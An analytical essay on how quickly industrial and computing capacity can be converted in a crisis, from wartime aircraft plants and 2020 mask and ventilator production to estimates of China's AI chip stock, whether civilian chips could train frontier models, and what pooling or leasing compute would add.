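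*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024) isolates the effect of demand on productivity using monthly reports that American aircraft manufacturers had to file during the war. The data cover 61 plants and 83 models, in 204 combinations of plant and model. Military strategy determined whether the country wanted more bombers or more fighters in a given month, regardless of any one factory's merits. Ilzetzki therefore predicted each plant's orders for a type of aircraft, such as bombers, from the number that all the other plants were making. The paper then compares plants whose predicted orders rose with plants whose predicted orders did not, adjusting for each line's usual productivity and for changes that affected every plant in the same month. Ilzetzki's 2023 working paper explains the method in detail.

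For each extra 1 percent of demand, output per hour of work rose by about a third of a percent within a year. Productivity rose by a similar amount after allowing for floor space and the number of shifts a plant ran. If this relationship held for large changes, doubling a plant's orders would raise its output per hour by about a quarter, so the plant would need about 60 percent more labour to fill them. The relationship is not a safe guide to very large jumps, but it shows why a forecast that scales output in line with the workforce comes out too low.

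Extra demand raised productivity more in plants that were already busy, though the less busy plants improved too. Ilzetzki measured how busy a plant was by dividing the hours its staff worked by the hours they would have worked if the Monday morning shift had run round the clock. The median plant reached 52 percent at the end of 1942, against about 35 percent in normal times. In plants that had started out busier than the median, extra demand raised output per hour by about 60 percent more than it did in the others, and the gain in overall productivity was about twice as large.

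Managers in the busy plants had stronger reasons to change how they worked. After a rise in demand, they moved about 10 percent more of their production hours to smaller outside workshops, while the less busy plants hardly did so. They were also more likely to adopt production lines in place of building each aircraft almost by hand, though this evidence comes from counting reports in newspapers and company accounts and is suggestive at best. Absenteeism grew less in plants where people already worked long hours, perhaps because managers there took the problem seriously.

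All of these factories were already making aircraft, so the study measures how output grows once a plant is making the product. It leaves out the time a car plant needs to become an aircraft plant. It does report a delay of about nine months between spending money on a building and using the floor space. The study is also relevant to conversion efficiency, since a converted plant that looks inefficient in its early months may improve quickly if its government keeps demanding more.

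### Face masks and ventilators in 2020

Face masks are among the easiest products for a factory to switch to. China made roughly half of the world's masks before the coronavirus spread from Wuhan in January 2020, and could make about 20 million a day. By the government's count, capacity had reached 110 million a day on 29 February, about five times the level on 1 February, and daily output had risen twelvefold over the same period to 116 million. The twelvefold figure overstates the speed of the switch, because most factories were still closed for an extended holiday at the start of the month, and part of the rise came from existing mask makers returning to work.

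Newcomers supplied much of the rest. BYD, a maker of electric cars and batteries, announced in early February that it would produce masks. By its own account, it started on 17 February and was making 5 million a day by mid-March. It designed and built its own mask machines, so it did not have to wait for them as Detroit's carmakers had waited for machine tools in 1941.

The bottleneck then moved to melt-blown fabric, the fine plastic filter layer in the middle of a mask, and the fabric's price rose more than tenfold. The state oil company Sinopec, which makes the plastic, built new fabric lines and started the first in early March after about two weeks of work.

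BYD took longer to meet American quality standards than to produce masks in quantity. In April, California agreed to pay BYD about $1 billion for masks, most of them N95s, which filter out fine particles and protect hospital staff. American regulators did not certify BYD's N95s until June. BYD made its first mask under two weeks after deciding to produce them, but it took about four months from that decision to have certified N95s for American hospitals.

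Ventilators are much harder to make than masks, yet a Ford car-parts plant in Rawsonville, Michigan, that had never made them produced 50,000 within five months, as *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) recounts. The order was worth $336 million. Ford and its partner, General Electric's healthcare business, chose a simple design that a small company already produced and that ran on air pressure without electricity. This let them avoid the long period of drawing, testing and redesigning that held up the B-24. The ventilators had fewer functions than a hospital's best machines, which was acceptable in an emergency.

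### Bitcoin mines that became AI data centres

Bitcoin miners run huge numbers of chips that can do only one calculation, so a mining company that moves into AI has to replace all of them. It keeps the land, the electrical substation and the right to draw power from the grid. An existing grid connection is valuable because a new site in parts of the United States can wait years for a large one.

Core Scientific, one of the largest American bitcoin miners, agreed in June 2024 to convert about 200 megawatts of its capacity for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, and expected to have the space running in the first half of 2025. By early 2025 the two companies had raised the total to about 590 megawatts at six sites, not all of which had hosted mining. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server, that would power about 400,000 H100s.

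The work was slower than planned. A mine is often little more than a row of sheds with large fans, and its owner can switch it off when electricity is expensive. An AI data centre needs liquid cooling, backup power, fast network links and a building that can carry heavy racks. Common industry estimates put its cost per megawatt at about ten times that of a mine, excluding chips. In November 2025 CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year because a data-centre developer was running late. Press reports identified the project as Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas. Seventeen months after the first agreement, part of the conversion was still unfinished.

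The case supports counting cryptocurrency mines as a reserve of power, at least in a country where AI companies are short of it, but not as a reserve of compute, since none of the mining chips can be reused for AI. A refitted mine would add little in China, where data centres already stand vacant.

### What shortened the lag

Preparation made a large difference where it was funded. From 1938 the American armed services could place "educational orders", small contracts that taught a company how to make a weapon and tested its methods. The gun maker Winchester estimated that one such order let it begin full production of the M1 rifle a year earlier. The Army placed only two for tanks, and neither helped much. By contrast, the Army's general mobilisation plans, drawn up by officers with little industrial experience, assumed that civilian factories could adapt easily and would start on the day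 war was declared.

A shortage of one part could still delay production, as with the V-1's sheet metal. In November 1942 American factories had more than 10,000 unfinished tanks because there was not enough steel track.

Waiting for an order delayed the American conversion more than most of the engineering did. Thirteen months passed between Reuther's proposal and the ruling that stopped car production, and it took six more months to move nearly the whole industry to defence work. The companies had used part of the thirteen months to build new plants, order tools and learn about unfamiliar products. Without this preparation, the last stage would have taken longer than six months. A forecaster who uses the six-month figure should first check whether the rival has already done similar preparation.

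### Switching back

Companies hesitate to switch products partly because they expect to have to switch back. In 1941 car makers saw that arms work would require new tools, factories and training that would be of little use for making cars afterwards. Machine-tool firms feared that expanding would bankrupt them once the orders stopped. The government shortened both delays by taking on the risk. Its Defense Plant Corporation paid for factories and leased them to companies to run. Of the $1.53 billion it spent through the War Department, $767 million went on plants for car makers. It also bought a surplus pool of machine tools so contractors could get tools that were already made.

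Most of the car industry took a long time to return to civilian production. In the autumn of 1944, General Motors expected that by January it would have only 17 percent of the machine tools it needed to build cars at half its prewar rate. The rest were not due until June. Chrysler had to set up 24,000 machine tools and install 1,000 miles of conveyors. The executives warned that the first cars might not appear until nine months after victory in Europe. They had an incentive to give pessimistic estimates, since they wanted priority for machine tools and freedom to clear government property out of their plants.

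Ford's production chief predicted that the company could return to making cars in two months because it could make its own machine tools. Ford built its first postwar car on 3 July 1945, eight weeks after Germany surrendered. Output took far longer to recover. Strikes and steel shortages held the industry back, and in 1946 it made just over half as many cars as in 1941.

Some conversions are even harder to reverse. Core Scientific signed 12-year contracts with CoreWeave and removed the mining machines, so it cannot return those sites to mining if the price of bitcoin rises.

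## Whether chips running civilian services can train frontier models

Core Scientific had to replace its mining chips because they could do only one calculation. AI chips are more flexible, so a chip that ranks videos can start on a training job as soon as an engineer loads a different program. The lag for a single chip can therefore be minutes, compared with months for a car plant. Conversion efficiency is the larger problem. Many chips running civilian services are weak, scattered or poorly linked, which hinders some parts of building a frontier model much more than others.

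### Two estimates of China's chips

ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's compute in 2026. The two analysts compared results only after both had finished, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Aqib Zakaria counted chips by where they came from.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
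| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk's range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. The true total would be at either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a range of roughly 2.2 to 4 million is more reasonable.

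Over a third of the total is outside China, much of it in Southeast Asia. Latency, the delay as signals travel, is a weak reason to doubt that Chinese companies can use these chips for large-scale training, as ChinaTalk does. Training requires chips to exchange data quickly with one another, and chips in the same building can do so however far away the engineer is. A better reason to discount rented chips is that their owner, or the owner's government, could cut off access just when the rival wanted to switch them to training. The pool is still growing. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts it at about 1 million H100-equivalents this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

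Later estimates of smuggling are higher than Zakaria's. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and its figure is higher mainly because it assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites SemiAnalysis data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts for an H100 and its share of a server, that is over a million H100s. Smuggled chips are disproportionately important for training because smugglers have little reason to take the risk for poor chips.

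Nick Corvino estimated China's demand for inference chips from what people there use AI for. Corvino estimated that chatbots, business software, recommendations, video generation and surveillance would keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Operators need spare chips for peak hours, so Corvino assumed that inference chips work 55 percent of the time, which implies a total of 431,000 H100-equivalents.

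For training, Corvino started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised the figure by half in case of underreporting. Corvino then estimated that similar work at some twenty laboratories, plus image, video and self-driving models, would take 298 million chip-hours a year. A chip that trains for four months a year at 80 percent utilisation provides 2,336 hours, so the country would need about 128,000 training chips. Adding the inference chips gives the minimum of 558,000, which Corvino divided by an assumed utilisation of 20 percent to get 2.8 million.

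That last step seems to count some idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20 percent as the share of all chips China has bought that are in use at a given moment. But the 558,000 already includes idle chips, because Corvino allowed for quiet hours in inference and for the months when training chips have no model to train. On average, about 271,000 chips are in use at any moment, with 237,000 serving requests and 34,000 training. The table shows how much this changes the answer.

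| Share of fleet at work | Fleet, dividing 558,000 | Fleet, dividing 271,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20 percent | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30 percent | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

If the second calculation is right, the two estimates agree only if about a tenth of China's chips are working at a time. That is possible if many chips are still in crates, but it makes the match between the two totals weak support for either. Corvino acknowledged that both analysts might have made errors that cancel out.

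Better data on utilisation would help, but the published figures cover only some of China's chips. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* cites a Chinese press estimate that AI computing centres used 32 percent of their available chip-hours in the first half of 2024. The national figures for 2025 show 1.4 billion chip-hours used out of 3.8 billion, or 37 percent. But about 430,000 chips would provide 3.8 billion hours in a year, and by Zakaria's count China has several million.

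Corvino's breakdown also shows that little of this compute runs the services people usually think of as a reserve. Recommendation systems at companies such as Douyin, Taobao and Pinduoduo use an estimated 30,000 H100-equivalents. At 55 percent utilisation, that is about 55,000 installed, less than half the size of the training pool. Much of this work runs on specialised chips that could not train a language model. About 300 million casual users of AI need only 1,000 H100-equivalents in total, so closing free chatbots to them would free almost no compute. Business customers use more, an estimated 50,000. If these figures are anywhere near right, most of China's reserve is chips that are idle, still being installed or rented abroad, and the shopping and video companies hold a small part of it.

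### Exaflops and "dark compute"

The Chinese government publishes figures for the country's AI compute in exaflops, or quintillions of arithmetic operations a second. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports an industry ministry figure of 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, but the director of a national data institute gave about 2,400 for June, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) reports 2,592 at the end of September, up 146 percent from a year earlier.

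Converting these figures into chips requires knowing the arithmetic format. Chips can store a number in 64, 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and each halving of the length reduces precision but roughly doubles the speed. An H100 does 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and about 1,000 trillion on 16-bit ones. Xinhua's *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* gives the June figure in 16-bit format, so one official exaflop is about 1,000 H100s. China therefore had the equivalent of 2.2 million H100s in June and 2.6 million in September. Reading the June figure as 8-bit would give only 1.1 million.

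The official figure closest in date to Zakaria's count is 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, or 1.6 million H100-equivalents, from CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Zakaria's count is 1.8 million, excluding chips rented abroad. The official figure supports this count better than Corvino's estimate does, because the government presumably adds up data centres and Zakaria did not. It is unclear whether the official total includes smuggled chips. Also excluding them lowers Zakaria's count to 1.4 million, which is still within about 15 percent of the official figure.

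Other headlines based on the same statistics were more alarming. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* compared an earlier official total of 1,882 exaflops with the total for Chinese machines on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Top500 tests machines on more demanding high-precision arithmetic, and the article puts the official total at 120 to 230 exaflops on that standard. This is still several hundred times the total for the Chinese machines on the list, partly because Chinese institutions have stopped submitting their best machines.

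But hardly any commercial AI data centres, in China or elsewhere, appear on the Top500. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times the compute of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. That puts Colossus 2 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 1,100 exaflops in the Chinese ministry's units. The leading American supercomputer on the Top500 scores 1.8. The headline's method would therefore count Colossus 2 as hidden capacity about six hundred times as large as that supercomputer.

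### What a training run needs

In a training run, each chip or group of chips works on a different batch of text. It compares the model's predictions with the real text and calculates how each parameter should change. The chips must combine their corrections and update the model before the next step can begin. This repeats every few seconds for weeks or months.

During training, the links between chips have to carry corrections to the model's parameters. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each correction takes up 2 bytes, so a full set is 2 terabytes. Sending one set between two buildings over a connection of 100 gigabytes a second takes 20 seconds. If the calculation itself takes 10 seconds, the chips spend two thirds of their time waiting. When the same buildings serve users, they send out little more than text. A site producing a million word fragments a second sends about 4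 megabytes a second, or 1/25,000 of what the connection can carry. An owner who only wants to serve users therefore has no reason to buy fast links between buildings, or even between distant racks.

Large training runs need much faster links between chips than serving users does, and the difference is large enough that some researchers want to use it for arms control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers grouping chips in sets of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each set and very slow links to the outside. Such a cluster could serve users efficiently but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Some civilian clusters must already have a roughly similar layout by accident.

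A company can own many chips without having a training cluster. An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, distinguished "fake" clusters of 10,000 chips, spread over several sites, from "pseudo" ones, housed in one building but working on separate models. ChinaTalk translated these categories from reports of late 2024, and the situation has improved since. By June 2026 China had 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each, but that count doesn't show whether the chips at each site can work together.

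Training also takes more memory. A chip serving a model can store each parameter in one byte. Training typically also requires storing the corrections, a high-precision copy of the parameters and a running record of past corrections, for a total of about 16 bytes per parameter. The trillion-parameter model fits on 13 H100s for inference but needs about 200 for training, before counting intermediate results. A large civilian cluster has enough memory in total, but it has to split the model across more chips, which means sending more data over the links.

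Mixed hardware causes a different loss, because every chip waits for the slowest one at each step. If 900 chips run at full speed and 100 at half speed, and each gets the same amount of work, all 1,000 run at half speed and do the work of 500. The operator would get more done by switching the slow ones off. Engineers can give slow chips less work, but then they have to tune the job to a particular mixture of hardware. China's fleet includes at least five kinds of Nvidia chip and chips from about a dozen Chinese designers.

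Chip failures also disrupt training more than serving. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 loses one every four or five hours. A failure in a serving cluster means a few users have to resend their questions, but a failure in a training run stops everything until the software replaces the chip and goes back to the last saved copy of the model. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, so their owners must handle failures without its help.

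Finally, training a frontier model requires people who can write and run the software. Many of the local governments and companies that bought chips in 2023 had nobody who could schedule a large job or recover from failures. Most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips, and in late 2024 people in the Chinese industry described domestic chips as usable but not yet good to use. Some expected the transition to domestic chips to take three to five years, while others thought it would be easier because most models now have a similar design.

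### A trading firm's chips and staff

DeepSeek shows that a civilian owner of chips with the right staff can train a near-frontier model. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI to trade shares. The fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the American export controls of October 2022. He set up DeepSeek in 2023 to build general-purpose models, and its V3 model, released in December 2024, came close to the best American ones.

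The fund's chips were unusually suitable for conversion because it had bought many identical ones for training models, and its engineers had spent years making them work together. A company that had rented out the same chips one at a time would have been much further from having a model, even with the same number of H100-equivalents.

Even so, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a newer chip that Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market, rather than on the fund's old chips. The run took about two months. The conversion provided the people, the software and a place to experiment, but the final run needed new hardware. DeepSeek released weaker models within months of its founding, but V3 took over a year. Liang has repeatedly said that a shortage of compute holds the company back.

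Forecasters can therefore decide roughly which civilian chips to count by looking at where experienced training teams work. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have such teams and large fleets. A county computing centre with 2,000 domestic chips and a contractor for basic maintenance lacks both, although a better operator could take it over.

### Work that scattered chips can do

The demands described so far apply to pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text in one tightly synchronised run. Laboratories now do much of the remaining training through reinforcement learning. The model runs inference to attempt a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the laboratory adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely.

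The share of training work that is inference depends on the setup, but a rough calculation shows why it is often large. Learning from a word fragment takes about three times as much arithmetic as writing it, but a chip that is writing spends most of its time waiting for memory. If the chip uses 5 percent of its peak arithmetic speed when writing and 40 percent when learning, writing takes 20 units of time for every 7.5 spent learning. Inference then takes up nearly three quarters of the chip time.

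The attempts can run almost anywhere. Each group of chips needs only enough memory for one copy of the model, and groups do not have to wait for one another. If a chip fails, only a few attempts are lost. The results are text, so little data has to be sent back, and the learning cluster can send out an updated copy of the model periodically. Mixed hardware still causes some trouble because different chips round numbers differently, so the copy that writes an attempt may not quite match the one that learns from it.

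H100-equivalents understate how useful H20s are for generating the attempts a model learns from in reinforcement learning. China's 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but they could generate attempts about as fast as 1.5 million H100s. The H20's conversion efficiency is therefore about seven times as high for this part of reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

Dean also expects laboratories to devote less of their compute to pretraining. In that forecast, which Dean calls a best guess, the leading company uses 40 percent of its compute for training runs in 2026 and 40 percent of that, or 16 percent of the total, for pretraining. Pretraining's share of the total falls to 3 percent in early 2027. The rest goes to later training, experiments, making synthetic data and serving users. Experiments can often run on a modest cluster. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing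 the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used more of its research compute for experiments than for final training runs in 2024.

A rival still needs one good cluster to pretrain a strong model and update its weights during reinforcement learning. Scattered civilian chips can then do much of the other work, and may take over inference that the cluster was already running.

Companies can also spread pretraining across sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres, with very fast links between them. With slower links, each site can take many steps alone before the sites merge their changes. If the two buildings in the earlier example merge after every 100 steps, they calculate for 1,000 seconds and communicate for 20, so they waste 2 percent of their time instead of two thirds. However, each site's copy of the model drifts from the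 others between merges, so the combined model may learn less from the same amount of arithmetic. This effect tends to grow with the number of sites and the gap between merges.

Scher and Thiergart warned that several sites of about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run. They had in mind a government hiding a forbidden project, which would tolerate a good deal of waste, but a rival in a hurry might tolerate it too. Sites of this size are much more common than sites of 100,000 chips, so better methods for training across sites would increase the number of civilian chips worth counting in a forecast, even if no chips were moved.

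### Huang's argument that China has enough

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, made the strongest public claim for China's reserve in an April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that AI is a parallel computing problem and asked why China couldn't "put 4x, 10x, as many chips together", given its cheap energy. He also said that China had empty data centres with power already connected, and that the capacity Anthropic had used to train its Mythos model was abundant there. Nvidia wants permission to sell chips to China, so it benefits if American officials believe that withholding them achieves little. thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, complains that Huang wanted it both ways, claiming that Nvidia's chips are far better and that China can manage with more of the worse ones.

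The two claims are compatible if China has enough of the worse chips. Huang's multiple is about right on paper. An Nvidia B200 can do as much arithmetic per second as 3.3 Huawei 910Cs, and it has as much memory bandwidth as 2.5 of them.

ChinaTalk replied that such totals leave out what matters. Newer chips can work with 4-bit numbers, which roughly doubles their speed again, but an 8-bit comparison omits this gain. Slow memory also limits chips during inference, and slow links between weak chips mean that each added chip helps less. Huang answered the last point by saying that Huawei is a networking company. ChinaTalk objected that no network can match a chip's own memory.

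In a synchronised run, chips wait for late corrections, so slow links delay the model but don't change it. Slow links can damage learning only if the operator lets chips continue without waiting. ChinaTalk therefore goes too far when it suggests that slow links could stop a model from learning at all.

The size of the run settles more of this dispute than the quality of each chip does. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put xAI's Grok 3, the largest known training run when they wrote, at about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. They assume that a training cluster achieves 40 percent of its chips' speed on paper. An H100 working for 100 days at that rate does about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations at 16 bits, so the run needs:

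4 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3.5 × 10²¹ ≈ 116,000 H100s

With 8-bit arithmetic it would need about half as many. The same method gives about 1,200 for DeepSeek's V3, or 1,700 with Corvino's allowance for underreporting.

China's installed chips could clearly handle many runs of V3's size at once. A run the size of Grok 3 would take nearly all of the 128,000 training chips in Corvino's estimate, or half of them with 8-bit arithmetic. It would take about 775,000 H20s working as one cluster, more than half of those China bought. The Horinger site, which Cottier and Bye consider one of the largest in China, has 81,000 H100-equivalents. Only two of the other sites they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed it. So China could probably manage a run the size of Grok 3 by devoting one of its best sites to it, or by linking two.

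Matching Colossus 2's 1.1 million H100-equivalents would take about 1.5 million 910Cs, and Huawei had sold 907,000 by March 2026. China already has more data-centre power than it can use, so cheap electricity cannot make up for the missing chips. Huang is therefore right that China's stock is large enough to train very capable models, but it is not large enough to match the largest American runs. Nobody outside the companies can be sure where Mythos falls between those cases, and Epoch AI notes that it has little data on closed frontier models since early 2025.

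### What pooling would add

Any national effort would start by pooling chips that different companies already own. Berg and Ho estimated in 2025 that consolidating American compute in one organisation would multiply the compute of the largest project by four or five. The estimate appears in a footnote to a much larger plan, which would reach 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 by spending about the same share of national income as the Apollo programme. They thought pooling alone would bring forward the growth of training runs by about a year. This fits the earlier toy case, since the compute of leading projects was growing about fourfold a year.

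Even with the chips in one organisation, its staff would need time to scale up training. Berg and Ho point out that a jump in scale involves test runs, which engineers have to do one after another. They suspect this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected.

Epoch AI's newer estimates allow a check on the multiplier.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 |
|---|---|
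| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |
| Total | 6.1 million |

Pooling these five would give a single project 3.5 times OpenAI's compute. These five used under half of the world's working AI compute, which Epoch AI puts at about 16 million H100-equivalents if new chips take three months to install. The multiplier could be higher if the project also took over chips that serve cloud customers and recommendation systems. Most of the extra chips would have to come from five American companies that own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count.

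The American reserve is also likely to shrink, because the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic buy and rent has been growing faster than the world's total. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with a combined 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and their share grows by about a third each year. It doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five. By then, almost all the compute a government could pool would already be used for frontier AI, so consolidation would add little.

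China has proportionally more to gain from pooling its chips, because they are more dispersed. Technology companies, state telecom operators and local governments all built AI computing centres, and cities put at least 30 such projects out to tender in the first ten months of 2024. No public source gives each Chinese laboratory's share of the country's compute accurately enough to calculate a multiplier like the American one. According to ChinaTalk, China would have to concentrate its compute more than any American laboratory has, which would be difficult while its companies compete so hard.

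The *AI 2027* scenario supposes that China converts its civilian chips anyway. By the end of 2027, its national effort controls 12 percent of world compute, which is roughly 12 million H100-equivalents on Dean's totals, compared with 15 to 20 million for the leading American company. The 90 percent commitment is an assumption Dean made for a story about a race to superintelligence, with no evidence that Beijing plans it.

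Dean's forecast of the stock to be pooled implied about 2.4 million H100-equivalents under Chinese control at the end of 2025, a little below ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. It implies about 5.2 million for the end of 2026. Official capacity in September plus the chips rented abroad comes to about 3.6 million, so the total would have to grow by over 40 percent in one quarter to match the forecast. Official capacity grew by 19 percent in the quarter before.

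The scenario also treats every unit in the pool as equal. An H20 in a half-empty municipal centre and a smuggled B200 could both generate attempts for reinforcement learning, and for that work the simple total is a fair guide or even too low. For a single large pretraining run, most of China's 2.6 million H100-equivalents would be in the wrong place, so a forecaster should start from the few sites with about 80,000 each.

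## Whether a government or company would order the switch

In Dean's forecast, China moves 90 percent of its chips to advanced AI. Many of those chips would be technically easy to switch, but a government or company would still have to order it, and the owners would lose the income from the chips' current use.

### What the owner gives up

The biggest loss from switching is usually revenue. Meta earned about $160 billion from advertising in 2024, and its recommender systems help decide which advertisements people see. When Meta reorganised its AI laboratories in August 2025, analysts thought investors would still want that money (Goldman, 2025, *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*). In *Meta Superintelligence*, SemiAnalysis partly blamed Meta's and Google's disappointing language models on both companies putting most of their capital into their core businesses.

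Contracts are another obstacle. If Google took chips back from its cloud business for Google DeepMind, it would break its agreements with customers such as Anthropic. It would also strengthen one frontier developer partly by weakening another, so a forecast of total American frontier compute should hardly change.

Switching back is technically easy, because a chip can return to its old program in minutes, whereas Detroit's car makers had to refit their factories after the war. Winning back customers would be harder. A cloud company that evicted its customers for six months would find that many had settled with a competitor, and a video service that recommended worse videos for six months would lose viewers.

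Owners lose very little when their idle chips are diverted. Taking over China's half-empty municipal data centres would therefore cause the least loss, but they are also among the least suitable for training a frontier model.

### How the prize and the rival change the sum

An owner gains on average from a switch if:

Δp × (W + L) > D × T + K

Here Δp is how much the switch raises the owner's chance of getting ahead of its rival, W is what the owner gains by being ahead, and L is what it loses by falling behind. D is the income the owner gives up each month, T is the number of months, and K is the cost of moving the chips to the new task and back.

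Suppose a company would lose $500 million a month for six months and spend $1 billion on moving, for a total of $4 billion. The switch raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points. If winning is worth $50 billion and losing costs nothing, the expected gain is $2.5 billion and the company should not switch. If it also expects to lose $40 billion of its existing business should the rival win, the expected gain rises to $4.5 billion and it should switch, even though the prize for winning is the same.

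Nobody can measure in advance how much converting would improve an owner's chances (Δp), and the improvement depends on what the rival does. If two equal companies both convert, neither improves its chances and each is $4 billion poorer. Each may still convert, because it would be worse off if only the other did. Switches will therefore probably cluster, and a forecaster who treats ten owners' decisions as independent will underestimate the chance that most of them convert together.

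A government may order a switch that every owner would refuse, because it can consider losses that no company would, such as defeat in a war. But it may also care more than the owners about keeping hospitals, banks and payments running, which could make it more reluctant to order one.

### Meta in late 2025

Meta appears to have changed its priorities out of fear. In September 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. He promised the new Meta Superintelligence Labs "industry-leading levels of compute" and offered researchers enormous pay packages.

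It is less clear how many chips moved. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Meta's compute has shifted significantly towards frontier AI since mid-2025, when the split was roughly even. But it estimates that the laboratory had 1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, when Meta owned 2.3 million. If a fifth of Meta's chips were not yet running, as Epoch AI assumes for the world's chips as a whole, the laboratory's compute equalled about 54 percent of the working stock, and some of it was rented. On these figures, Meta had moved only a few percent of its own chips by the end of the year, though it may have moved many more since.

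From late 2025, Meta signed large contracts to rent compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which gave it less reason to take chips away from its advertising. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad, but they have fewer alternatives if their suppliers cut them off, so a Chinese company in Meta's position might have to convert more of its own chips.

Meta's laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. SemiAnalysis wrote in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that the model was arguably a relative step backwards for Meta. Even an owner willing to pay for the switch had not reached the frontier in about its first half-year.

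### The lease of Colossus 1

A company can also give up its chips to a competitor. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, the data centre in Memphis that xAI had built to train its Grok models. SpaceX had absorbed xAI by then. Epoch AI puts the site's capacity at about 300,000 H100-equivalents in its May newsletter and 276,000 in its data centre directory. Either figure is about half of what xAI had at its two Colossus sites at the end of 2025.

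The switch was quick. Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* reports that Anthropic expected access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month" and planned to use them to serve its paying subscribers. Anthropic had roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The lease increased that by as much as a quarter, which is about two months of growth for a company whose compute quadruples each year.

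Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* attributes the deal to the site's mixture of chip types, which made it a poor place to train, and to SpaceX's desire for revenue before selling shares to the public. xAI trained Grok 3 at the site, so the headline's claim that it couldn't be used to train Grok is too strong. But xAI was moving its training to Colossus 2, where it could use a single generation of chip, and the old site was worth more to Anthropic for inference than to xAI for training.

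The lease does not change a forecast of total American frontier compute, because both companies are frontier developers. It does change a forecast of Anthropic's strength, in which Colossus 1 was convertible capacity until May and committed capacity afterwards. A forecaster who assumed that no company would lease half its main sites to a direct rival would have missed this change.

The deal also gives an upper estimate of the rent an owner would lose by switching. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. If all of that paid for the 300,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1, each would rent for $50,000 a year, or $5.70 an hour. The real rate is lower because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2. At $5.70 an hour, an owner who used 116,000 H100s for 100 days, enough for a run the size of Grok 3, would forgo about $1.6 billion in rent, which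 a company with tens of billions at stake could afford.

High rents can also lead a company to lease out chips that its own laboratory would otherwise use. SemiAnalysis reports that SpaceX's AI business now sells $26 billion a year of capacity to Anthropic and Google. A company with a weak model can earn more by leasing its chips than by trying to catch up, in which case a forecaster should expect its strongest competitors to get the compute.

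### Priority orders in the United States

The American government can compel a switch under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I, "Priorities and Allocations", lets the President require companies to fill orders needed for national defence before any others. The Act also protects a company from damages if obeying such an order makes it break other contracts, so an owner ordered to supply computing time would not owe damages to the customers it displaced. The government would pay for the computing time, but those customers could still leave permanently.

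The Defense Department routinely uses priority orders for military supplies. In March 2020 President Trump told the health department to use Title I to make General Motors build ventilators, and a $489 million contract for 30,000 of them followed in April. General Motors was already preparing to make ventilators with a small manufacturer, so the order did more to settle the terms than to start the switch.

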